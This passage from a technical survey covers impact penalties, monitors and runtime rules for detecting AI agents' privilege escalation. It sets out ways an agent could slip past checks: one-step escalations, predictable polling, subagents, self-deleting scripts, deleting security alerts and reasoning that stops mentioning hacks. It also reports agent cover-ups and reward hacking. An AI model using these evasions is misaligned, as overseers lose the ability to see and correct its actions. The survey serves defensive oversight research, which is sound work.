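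Yu and colleagues avoided this problem because agents in their simulator can't gain authority through a credential or another program. They suggest that an auditor of a working system could reconstruct an agent's reach from its active tokens, stored login sessions and credentials passed to it by others. The reconstruction can't be complete in every system. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible set of permission rules, whether someone could eventually obtain a particular right. A system with a fixed number of users and files is easier in principle, but the calculation can still take too long to be useful. Auditors therefore have to decide what to count, for example every credential the agent has seen but not every bug it might discover. Attainable utility preservation, a penalty on changes in an agent's ability to pursue other goals, avoids listing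 permissions but still requires an estimate of what the agent could do.

The choice of time step can change an agent's score even when its actions stay the same. If the agent in Episode A puts its three administrator commands into one script, its summed excess falls from 12 to 4. Measuring in seconds prevents this, but it gives an agent a higher score when a legitimate installation runs slowly on an old machine. CreepScope also records the agent's permissions only once per step, just before the agent acts. If a script gains administrator rights, uses them and drops them within one step, the escalation would not appear in these records, and the episode would score zero on all four measures.

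Summed excess also doesn't reflect how much an agent reads in a single step. If the agent copies every salary record into its context during one step as administrator, its summed excess is 4, the same as if it had opened an empty folder. A designer could add a penalty for each category of sensitive data the agent reads, similar to the count in *OverAct*, and base its size on the harm that disclosure would cause. The monitor would then have to record which files the agent opened as well as which ones it had permission to open.

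## Impact penalties computed at every step

Scoring privileges directly requires someone to list what the agent may do and decide how serious each kind of excess is. An *impact measure* is a general penalty on how much an agent changes its surroundings or its own options, and is meant to work without such lists. Designers add it to the task reward to discourage side effects that nobody thought to name. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that should carry a box across a room without breaking vases.

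At each step t, the agent's reward becomes:

task reward − β × d(s_t, b_t)

Here b_t is the *baseline* state, d measures how far the current state s_t departs from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. The weight must be low enough that an agent asked to make an omelette will still break eggs, but high enough that it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

Unlike the distance-impact penalties described earlier, penalties of this form don't have to cancel out when an agent returns to its starting state, so they might catch Episode A, depending on the choice of d and b_t.

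### Lost options and changed options

*Relative reachability* measures how many states the agent can no longer get to. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In a predictable environment it equals γ^n, where n is the smallest number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

d(s_t, b_t) = average of max(R(b_t; y) − R(s_t; y), 0)

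Relative reachability heavily penalizes pushing a box into a corner, because the agent can never again reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. But it counts any gain in reachability as zero. An agent that becomes an administrator can reach more states than before, and it can still reach the old ones, at worst after one extra step to drop the rights, so the penalty for the escalation is almost zero.

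*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, counts gains as well. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is:

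PENALTY(s, a) = |Q_1(s, a) − Q_1(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_n(s, a) − Q_n(s, ∅)|

The agent's reward is the task reward minus λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s). SCALE is usually the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅), so the penalty is a proportion of what the agent could achieve if it did nothing at that step.

Turner and colleagues count gains in an agent's options as well as losses because an agent might avoid being shut down. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, hiding from its operators leaves it with more options than doing nothing would, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Because AUP counts gains, it can also register a gain in access.

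### Three baselines and four episodes

The *starting-state* baseline is the state at the beginning of the episode. The *initial-inaction* baseline is the state the system would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The *stepwise-inaction* baseline is the state the system would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The AUP formula above uses the stepwise-inaction baseline.

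To compare them, we assume that administrator rights change the agent's attainable value by 4 and access to the neighbouring project's files changes it by 1, matching the severity scores used earlier. We also assume that nobody else changes the system, and we leave out the penalty for the repair itself. The starting-state and initial-inaction baselines then give the same totals.

| Episode | All changes, start or initial inaction | All changes, stepwise | Losses only, start or initial inaction | Losses only, stepwise |
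|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: administrator for 3 steps, then restored | 12 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| B: neighbour's files for 20 steps, then restored | 20 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C: administrator from step 11 to the end | 120 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D: administrator three times, one step each | 12 | 24 | 0 | 12 |

The first column of totals is identical to summed excess. The second is AUP in its usual form. It gives Episode A a penalty of 4 for gaining the rights and another 4 for giving them up, because doing nothing at that point would have left them in place. Holding the rights adds no penalty, so the agent in Episode C, which never gives them up, receives half the penalty of the agent in Episode A. The last column is worse still, since it penalises only handing access back.

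The first two baselines produce different penalties when other people change the system. If a colleague deletes a file while the agent is working, the starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for the missing file, which gives the agent a reason to stop the colleague. The initial-inaction baseline doesn't penalize the agent, because the colleague would have deleted the file even if the agent had done nothing.

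### When escalation is always one step away

Becoming an administrator may make very little difference to what the agent could achieve, although the table assumes a large one. Q_i(s, ∅) is the value of doing nothing for one step and then pursuing goal i by the best available route, even if that route is forbidden. If the agent could become an administrator at any time with a single command, doing nothing now would only delay it by one step.

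Suppose an auxiliary goal requires administrator rights and is worth X to an agent that has them. It is worth γX to an agent one step away from having them. With γ = 0.99, escalating raises the attainable value by about 1% compared with doing nothing, and giving up the rights lowers it by 1%, so the total penalty for doing both is about 0.02λ. In the earlier example, the agent gained 0.35 by escalating and restoring the original state, so λ would have to exceed 17 to deter it. But in the experiments by Turner and colleagues, agents never reached the goal when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and with it the chance to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty outweighed the reward of 1.

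A proof in Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) puts a general limit on the charge. If an agent can reliably get from either of two states to the other within k steps, their attainable values for a goal that pays between 0 and 1 per step differ by at most:

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the limit is 1 for k = 1 and about 9.6 for k = 10, while the highest possible value is 100. The paper treats this as an advantage, because an agent can move a crate and put it back with little penalty. The penalty is small for the same reason when an agent escalates its privileges in a way it can easily reverse and repeat.

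Turner and colleagues found the same effect in a test where an agent had two steps in which to disable its off-switch. The penalty for disabling it on the first step was only 1, even though shutdown would have left the agent unable to do anything, because the agent could still have disabled the switch on the second step. Their solution was to compare what would happen if the agent then did nothing for several more steps, which they call a rollout. After a few idle steps, one copy of the agent is switched off and the other is not, so the penalty is large. Rollouts don't help when an escalation route stays open, because however long both copies wait, the one without administrator rights can still get them with one command.

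The penalty would be larger if the agent's estimates of attainable value left out the escalation route, because gaining the new rights would then change those estimates a lot. So this protection weakens as the estimates improve.

### The open door

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses an open door to show what is wrong with the stepwise baseline. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house.

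With rollouts, the stepwise baseline predicts that the vase will break and penalizes the agent for this when it opens the door. This penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the baseline now includes the broken vase and the agent has no reason to prevent it. The initial-inaction baseline always compares the house with how it would be if the agent had never opened the door. The vase would be intact in that case, so closing the door reduces the penalty. The 2020 paper recommends this baseline.

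Temporary access is like the door example. Suppose a repair needs administrator rights for one step, and leaving them in place would let an outsider in later. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to hand them back, and AUP adds a small reason to keep them. With the initial-inaction baseline, the penalties continue until the agent gives up the rights. Giving them up doesn't cancel the earlier penalties.

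But an agent that benefits from undoing its effects may also undo the ones its operators wanted. In another of Krakovna's examples, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Under the initial-inaction baseline, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Researchers call this *offsetting*. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe an agent that does this as one that "covers up its tracks".

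The agent repairing the report could similarly break the job again after earning its reward. If becoming an administrator sends an alert to the security team, the agent could also delete that alert. Deleting it brings the system closer to the baseline, just as giving up the rights does, because no alert would exist if the agent had done nothing.

### Attempts to allow only useful undoing

One remedy is to keep the initial-inaction baseline but reward the agent in every state where the task remains done. The agent would then lose its reward if it broke the report job again. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the harmful effects of keeping the task done. Some tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off.

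They suggest using a causal graph to work out which effects are consequences of completing the task. The agent could then undo its other effects, such as the open door, but not those consequences. They leave open how to do this for tasks that earn rewards throughout an episode. Neither remedy would protect the security alert, because the escalation causes the alert, which has nothing to do with whether the report works.

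A designer could instead restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward, so that finished work becomes part of the baseline. But if the agent is still an administrator when it earns the reward, its administrator rights become part of the baseline too.

All the inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. A self-driving car compared with that baseline would incur no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. An agent that keeps a live database running is in a similar position, because doing nothing would cause an outage, and many kinds of damage look minor next to that.

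### Subagents

AUP measures what the agent itself could do. The online essay *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how an agent can exploit this by building a second agent. In its example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and the penalty measures changes in how quickly the robot could reach a red one. The robot assembles another robot from nearby parts and programs it to stay still for two turns and then act freely.

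With the stepwise baseline, the first robot incurs no penalty for switching on the second, because it can still reach the red button just as quickly. From then on the first robot does nothing, so its penalty is always zero and the second robot is unrestricted. The initial-inaction baseline leaves some restrictions in place, but the second robot can still take a short cut past the red button that would have incurred a penalty for the first, provided that the second doesn't obey the first's orders. If it did, the first robot could order it to press the red button, and the penalty would count that as a gain in the first robot's abilities.

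The essay generalises this to any case where an agent limits its own future actions in advance. For example, the agent could write a script that uses administrator rights to copy one protected file and then deletes itself. The script adds little to the agent's ability to achieve most other goals, so the penalty is small. Anthropic's reports of self-deleting workaround scripts, and of subagents started with their permission checks off, suggest that current agents can already build the tools for this.

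The objection damages AUP more than it damages relative reachability, because AUP is meant to stop an agent from gaining power, and the agent can still gain power by building a subagent. Building a subagent doesn't get around relative reachability, which is meant to stop the agent from losing options.

With many auxiliary goals, the agent would have to keep many values unchanged at once. According to the essay, this is harder, but a capable agent would probably manage it. In the comments below the essay, one reader argued that a robust measure would have to use specific knowledge of the environment, and another replied that simple measures already scale to complex environments. The essay also argues that a penalty can't easily include the subagent's actions, because it is hard to define what counts as a subagent. This is less of a problem on a computer, where the operating system records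 which program started which, but an agent could still hand work to a program it didn't start.

### Experiments in simulated worlds

The early experiments used gridworlds to test whether each penalty created bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents for 10,000 episodes in each of several small environments. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry customer. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because letting the customer eat it would have caused an irreversible change. In the vase environment, agents using discounted relative reachability with the initial-inaction baseline showed the offsetting described above. With the stepwise baseline, agents using either measure avoided interference, offsetting and pushing a box into a corner. The researchers chose the weight for each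 penalty that gave the best results on a hidden measure of safe performance, so the comparison is between the penalties' best results.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds. An agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points on a hidden score for causing the side effect, such as bumping into a person or disabling the off-switch. AUP with 30 random auxiliary goals got the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests, and a version of AUP that penalised only losses failed the off-switch test. The successful version of AUP planned with a perfect model of its world, and a version without a model disabled the off-switch.

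In 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for remaining able to complete future tasks, relative to an initial-inaction baseline. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, agents without this reward caused three side effects per episode. Agents rewarded for being able to return to the starting state also caused three, since collecting a coin made returning impossible. The future-task reward, which a neural network had to approximate in this puzzle, reduced the average to 1.04.

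Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live and die by simple rules. SafeLife has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. Agents earned rewards for creating or removing cells of certain colours, and the researchers counted damage to green patterns, damage that did not affect the reward. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network had derived from random exploration. The table compares AUP with the same training algorithm without a penalty.

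| Task | Side effects with AUP, compared with no penalty | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of the reward without a penalty |

These reductions are substantial, but the agents were tested on the levels they had trained on. The results also depended on the penalty's weight, λ. In further runs of the first task, a final λ of 0.1 gave an average reward of 30.9. Raising it to 0.5 roughly halved the side effects but cut the reward to 12.1, and at 5 the agents earned no reward. Raising λ to catch a one-step escalation could therefore also make an agent worse at its task.

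The score for side effects compared the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked if the agent had done nothing. An agent that damaged a pattern and rebuilt it exactly would have scored perfectly. So although AUP computes its penalty at every step, the experiment tested only whether it reduced the damage left at the end of an episode.

### Adapting AUP to language-model agents

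AUP originally assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends AUP to partial observation by calculating attainable value from what the agent believes, given its history. In principle, such a penalty could reflect some of what remains after the agent restores the original state, such as its knowledge of a password it has read.

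Calculating attainable value for a language model is difficult, and the most recent adaptation, from May 2026, avoids it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller language models. Each overseer i gives an action a score q_i(s, a). The system compares this with its score for a cautious default action a_0 and chooses the action with the highest value of:

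U(s, a) − λ_t × (|q_1(s, a) − q_1(s, a_0)| + … + |q_n(s, a) − q_n(s, a_0)|)

U is the main agent's own rating. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of violations, α, instead of λ. After each decision, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and adds η × (loss − α) to λ, where η is a step size, so the penalty grows after a violation and shrinks after a safe action. Overman and Bayati prove that if the default action is always safe and the overseers can tell it apart from the alternatives, the long-run rate of violations falls to α or below.

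They tested this on 300 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch ten times, each time with a random sample of four files from the project for context. The least thorough patch was the default.

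| How the system chose a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates stayed close to the targets, but at the 5% target the system solved about half as many problems as it did without oversight. In a text-based adventure game, a 10% target reduced the violation rate from 21.5% without oversight to 10.9%, while the average reward fell only from 54 to 49.

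The software test would not have caught a transient escalation, because the overseers read finished patches and not the commands that produced them. The method could score individual commands, with "do nothing" as the default. Overseers might then recognise a command that grants administrator rights, even if the agent was always one step away from having those rights. Two problems would remain. The formula penalises differences in either direction, so it would also penalise a command that the overseers consider safer than doing nothing, such as giving up the rights. The system also adjusts λ using the violations it observes, so an escalation that nobody notices counts as a safe action and weakens the penalty.

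None of these experiments measured privileges in a real computer system, and no published test of an impact measure appears to have done so. The most similar training experiments penalise excess privilege or broken rules directly. Tu and Tu wanted agents to prefer less authority, so they chose penalties that, unlike potential-based shaping, can change which strategy is best. In Li and Shi's simulated tasks, adding a penalty for rule-breaking to the outcome reward brought violations close to zero while agents still completed most tasks. On a harder benchmark that their small model rarely solved, a penalty for harmful actions cut those actions to about a sixth.

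## Watching the agent while it works

Every measure that adds up excess privilege step by step requires someone or something to read the agent's authority during the episode. A program that does this is called a monitor. It can inspect the system at intervals (*polling*) or inspect each relevant action or change as it happens (*event-driven* monitoring).

Monitors also differ in whether they can stop an escalation. A monitor that only detects raises an alarm, but by then the agent may already have read a secret file. A blocking monitor examines an action before it runs and can refuse it. Polling can only detect, because it checks states the system has already reached, though an alarm may still lead someone to revoke the access or stop the episode.

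### How often polling catches a short escalation

Suppose a monitor reads the list of administrators every 10 steps, starting at a random step from 1 to 10. In Episode A, the agent is on the list at steps 11, 12 and 13. The monitor catches the escalation only if its first inspection was at step 1, 2 or 3, which happens 30% of the time. In general, the chance of catching an escalation is its length divided by the polling interval, up to 100%.

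| Steps between inspections | Inspections in 40 steps | Chance of catching 1 step | Chance of catching 3 steps | Chance of catching 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| 10 | 4 | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 5 | 8 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | 13 or 14 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Polling every 10 steps is therefore certain to catch Episodes B and C, which last 20 and 30 steps. It has at most a 30% chance of catching Episode D, in which the agent is administrator for three single steps. The chance is lower if two of those steps are a multiple of 10 apart, because any polling schedule that catches one also catches the other.

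If the inspections always come at steps 10, 20, 30 and 40, the monitor misses the escalation in Episode A however often the agent repeats it. With a random start, the monitor has about a 97% chance of catching it at least once in 10 repetitions. The difference matters most in training, where a fixed schedule would penalise some escalations every time and others never, and the model would learn to use the second kind. Even with a random start, the first inspection reveals when the rest will come. Inspecting each step with a probability of one in 10 avoids this with the same average number of inspections, and catches a three-step escalation 27% of the time.

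If the agent gains 0.35 from escalating, as before, and there are no false alarms, polling every 10 steps deters a three-step escalation only if the penalty exceeds 0.35/0.3, or about 1.17. The penalty must exceed 3.5 to deter a one-step escalation.

### What event-driven monitoring needs

An event-driven monitor doesn't depend on the length of an escalation, and can register one that begins and ends within a single step. But it only knows about changes that produce an event. In the report-repair example, it would need to receive at least these:

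- changes to the list of administrators or to a folder's permissions;
- commands that run with administrator rights through sudo;
- logins and tokens that carry administrator authority;
- scheduled scripts that start with administrator rights.

The monitor misses every escalation through a route that produces no event. Occasional polling is a useful supplement because it can find access the agent still holds, even when nothing recorded how the agent got it.

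The same problem exists across a whole company, where some agents may run unmonitored. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, list six claims that independent evaluators working inside an AI company should test. The first is that monitors cover every context in which the company uses its agents internally, and the second is that the monitors would detect a rogue agent.

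### What monitors read

Monitors can draw on several kinds of evidence, and each would reveal something different about Episode A.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What operators would still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Permission changes | The agent's account joins the list of administrators at step 11 and leaves after step 13 | What the agent did with the rights |
| Tool calls and results | The commands the agent ran as administrator and the text it got back | What other programs did as a result |
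| Network activity | Requests to other machines, such as the company's account server | What happened on the agent's own machine |
| Written reasoning | Why the agent wanted the rights, perhaps before it took them | Whether the reasoning is complete and accurate |

Permission changes are the most direct evidence of excess privilege, and simple software can interpret them. Network activity can reveal an intrusion even if nobody is reading the agent's commands, as when unusual requests to OpenAI's account systems triggered the July alert. Tool calls and reasoning are harder to interpret, so developers often have another AI model review them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this as typical practice alongside traditional security and network monitoring. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, AI monitors are now the main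 way developers oversee the agents they use internally.

Written reasoning is the only one of the four that may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it alongside other safety methods and warns that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

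### Rules that later steps cannot repair

A monitor needs a criterion for raising an alarm. For Episode A, a suitable rule is "never hold administrator rights without approval". Formally, for every step t:

if admin(t), then approved(t)

Here admin(t) is true if the agent has administrator rights at step t. approved(t) is true if someone approved those rights at or before step t and the approval still applies.

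A *prefix* is the first few steps of a trajectory. In Episode A, the prefix that ends at step 11 already breaks the rule, because the agent is an administrator and nobody has approved it. Nothing the agent does in steps 12 to 40 can repair the violation, including giving up the rights or getting approval afterwards. Computer scientists call a rule a *safety property* if every violation shows up in some prefix that no later steps can repair.

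An agent cannot break the rule "hold no administrator rights at the end of the episode" while it still has a step left in which to give up those rights. An end-state check enforces this rule, so it treats an agent that gains the rights and then gives them up as fully compliant.

Checking the first rule takes very little memory. The monitor stores the current approvals and compares them with the agent's rights at each step, without rereading the trajectory. If approvals have a time limit, the monitor also needs a clock. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, test an eight-hour limit with MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against rules about time and data. In a log they wrote for the test, MonPoly accepted an action six hours after the authorisation, flagged the same action at 40 hours, and accepted it again four hours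 after a new authorisation.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that the simplest logic for rules about the past has no arithmetic. A rule in that logic can require an alarm within a certain number of steps, but it can't directly limit a rate over a moving window. A cap on total excess also needs arithmetic, so an operator would have to use a richer logic or keep the running total in separate software.

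### Testing rules on recorded episodes

Kekatos and colleagues tested approval rules on episodes that other researchers had recorded. They wrote five rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending information out, or changing a device or setting. Software sorted the agents' tool calls into these types by looking for words such as "delete" in the tools' names.

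One set of recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In STAC, a collection of attacks built from steps that look harmless individually, they flagged 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%). The other 136 ended in actions outside the five types the rules cover, such as calendar changes.

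The high rate of false alarms came mainly from the recordings. AgentDojo's agents get one message from the user and then work alone, so nobody can approve anything. The condition "without approval" was therefore always true, and the rules flagged every risky type of action. The problem was worst in the banking tasks, where legitimate work consists largely of moving money. The rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks there and 79.2% of harmless runs.

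Other settings do contain approvals. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded episodes from τ-bench, where the agent's policy requires it to ask customers before changing their records. In 52.5% of them, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. A rule based on approval could separate authorised from unauthorised actions in such episodes, but the researchers couldn't measure its accuracy because τ-bench has no labelled attacks.

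A more specific rule reduced false alarms. In the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule against any unapproved transfer with one against transfers to a payee who had not appeared in the customer's earlier account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates are based on only 25 harmless runs. Across 700 harmless banking runs with many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

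Rules about actions also miss harm done through words. On R-Judge, a set of agent records that includes privacy leaks and unsafe advice, the five rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. This matters less for privilege escalation, which changes what an agent can do and so should leave evidence in permissions or actions.

### Blocking an action before it runs

The AgentDojo recordings also show that an alarm may leave little time to respond. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule flagged something before the final harmful call, with a median lead of one tool call. In another 17.7%, a rule flagged only the final harmful call. A person who reads an alarm a few minutes later would usually be too late, but software that checks each call before running it could intervene in both groups. This is an estimate from recordings, and an agent might have tried something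 else after a refusal.

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), Kamath, Zhang and colleagues tested blocking on working agents. Their software, Agent-C, checks each tool call while the model is still writing it. It adds the proposed call to the trajectory so far and checks whether the result breaks a rule, using a solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together. If the call breaks a rule, the model has to generate it again. After too many failed attempts, Agent-C replaces the call with an error message that changes nothing.

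One of the rules allows the agent to open an order only if an earlier step has identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. In one example, a customer called Sofia Li asked to return a camera and gave an order number. With DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a language model to judge whether an agent is following a written policy, the agent opened the order immediately and disclosed its details. Agent-C blocked the same call and steered the agent towards authenticating the customer first.

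On τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised the share of episodes that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Some increase is expected, since tasks completed by breaking a rule don't count. But the figures show that blocking need not make agents less useful, provided they can try a permitted action next.

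The 100% figure follows from the design. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trajectory complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. The proof covers the rules as developers wrote them, so rules about administrator rights would have to include every way an agent could gain those rights. Agent-C must also have accurate information about the system, such as who owns an order.

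*ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that tries to intervene before a violation occurs. It calculates the probability of a future violation using a learned model of how an agent moves between types of situation. In the report-repair example, such a monitor might react when the agent starts searching for passwords, before it has any excess privilege. In the paper's tests, there was a trade-off between preventing violations and letting agents finish their tasks. The monitor can also wrongly flag an agent that would have stopped on its own, an error avoided by a monitor that reacts only after the agent has broken a rule about administrator rights.

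### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare enough. Suppose one episode in a million contains a transient escalation. The monitor detects 99% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of honest episodes. In a million episodes, it raises on average 0.99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is:

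0.99 / (0.99 + 999.999) ≈ 0.001

So only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each, finding one real case takes about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms in a row may also stop reading carefully and miss the real one.

The assumed rate is plausible, given that Anthropic reported clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts with early versions of Mythos Preview. But the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on this rate. With the same monitor, it is about half if one episode in 1,000 contains an escalation, and about 91% if one in 100 does. Monitors are therefore more useful where operators have reason to expect escalation, such as in hacking tests or tasks that the agent can't complete by permitted means.

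Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% barely helps, because it still leaves about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% leaves about 100. The false-alarm rate must also be measured over whole episodes. If a monitor makes a separate judgement at each of 40 steps, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will flag about 3.9% of honest episodes, or 39,000 in a million.

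Operators can pass every alarm to a second, slower monitor. If the second monitor confirms 99% of real cases and 1% of false alarms, about 10 false alarms remain for every real one. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. But if someone approved an elevation in a conversation and neither monitor has a record of the approval, both will probably flag the elevation.

The five rules of Kekatos and colleagues would be unusable on ordinary work at this scale. With a false-alarm rate of 29.3%, they would flag about 293,000 of every million honest episodes. Kekatos and colleagues describe the rules as suitable for selecting episodes for human review, but not for blocking. Checking actual administrator rights against a complete list of approvals should raise far fewer false alarms, because an honest agent would trigger one only when the list was wrong.

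When the monitor blocks actions, false alarms take up less of the reviewers' time but interrupt legitimate work. The interruption may be small if the agent can ask for approval and continue, so operators might accept more false alarms from a monitor that blocks administrator commands than from one that calls the security team at night.

### Delay, computing cost and privacy

Simple rules add almost no delay. *AgentSpec* (2025), a system that enforces developer-written rules, took an average of 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate its conditions for agents that write code, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds. For agents that control simulated or physical bodies, the averages were 1.11 milliseconds and 9.82 seconds. At the slower speed, 40 evaluations would take about 0.11 seconds. In the tests by Kekatos and colleagues, MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second and used no more than 14 megabytes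 of memory.

More complex checks can take longer. Kamath and colleagues allowed their solver up to two minutes per query. When an action breaks a rule, AgentSpec can also ask a language model to examine the action, and the delay then depends on that model.

Using a language model for every check takes more time and computation. If it takes five seconds to judge an action and the agent must wait, a 40-step episode takes an extra 200 seconds. A monitor that rereads the trajectory from the beginning at each step also processes 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 steps' worth of text, compared with 40 for one that reads it once at the end. Developers can reduce this processing by reusing earlier computation or by checking only certain actions. AgentPex, the tool by Sharma and colleagues, reads each trajectory after the episode, but before it judges the agent's behaviour, it still makes a separate language model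 call for each category of rule it extracts.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards doesn't slow it down, but it can't prevent them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI responded after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people beyond the scope of their task. The institute paused its highest-risk tests of this kind, then added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access before resuming most of its work.

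Monitoring also affects privacy, because a monitor that reads tool results and reasoning has access to whatever the agent sees, including customers' messages and salary records. The people who review its alarms may see the same data. Reading less can make the monitor less accurate. In the study by Kekatos and colleagues, the five general rules used only the type of each action and raised far more false alarms than the payee rule, which required data on whom each customer was paying. One compromise is to monitor permission changes continuously and let reviewers open the agent's messages only after an alarm.

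The monitor itself then has a lot of authority, because it needs access to sensitive data and, if it blocks actions, can interrupt the company's work. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn, who include the monitors' trustworthiness among the claims that evaluators should test.

### When the monitor's verdict becomes a penalty

Developers can also use a monitor in training by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every episode it flags. This gives the agent a reason to stop escalating, but it also favours escalation the monitor tends to miss.

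Suppose an agent's escalations take two forms that are equally common before training. The monitor detects 99% of the first form and 20% of the second, so its overall detection rate is about 60%. Each escalation adds 0.35 to the agent's reward, and each alarm subtracts 1. The average reward is therefore −0.64 for the first form and 0.15 for the second. Training would tend to eliminate the first form and reinforce the second, and the detection rate would fall towards 20%. Developers would see fewer alarms and might conclude that the agent had stopped escalating.

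The risk is greater when the monitor reads what the agent writes, because an agent can change its description of an action without changing the action. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes evidence of this from Google's October 2026 safety report for its model Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

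Over the same run, features associated with reward hacking increased by 26% in the model's solutions. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacks about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacks less often.

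The run was small, was not part of any production model, and involved reward hacking rather than unauthorised access. The same mechanism could apply to privileges. Penalising a model for writing "I will make myself an administrator" could train it to leave out that sentence, whether or not it still makes itself an administrator.

Developers can base the penalty on the agent's actual permissions instead, and use its reasoning only to raise alarms. The agent can't reduce this penalty by describing its actions differently, although the penalty will still favour any route that the permission monitor doesn't cover. Even if the reasoning doesn't affect the reward, developers who respond to alarms by retraining the model until the alarms stop may end up selecting a model whose reasoning no longer mentions what it does.

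## Audit logs

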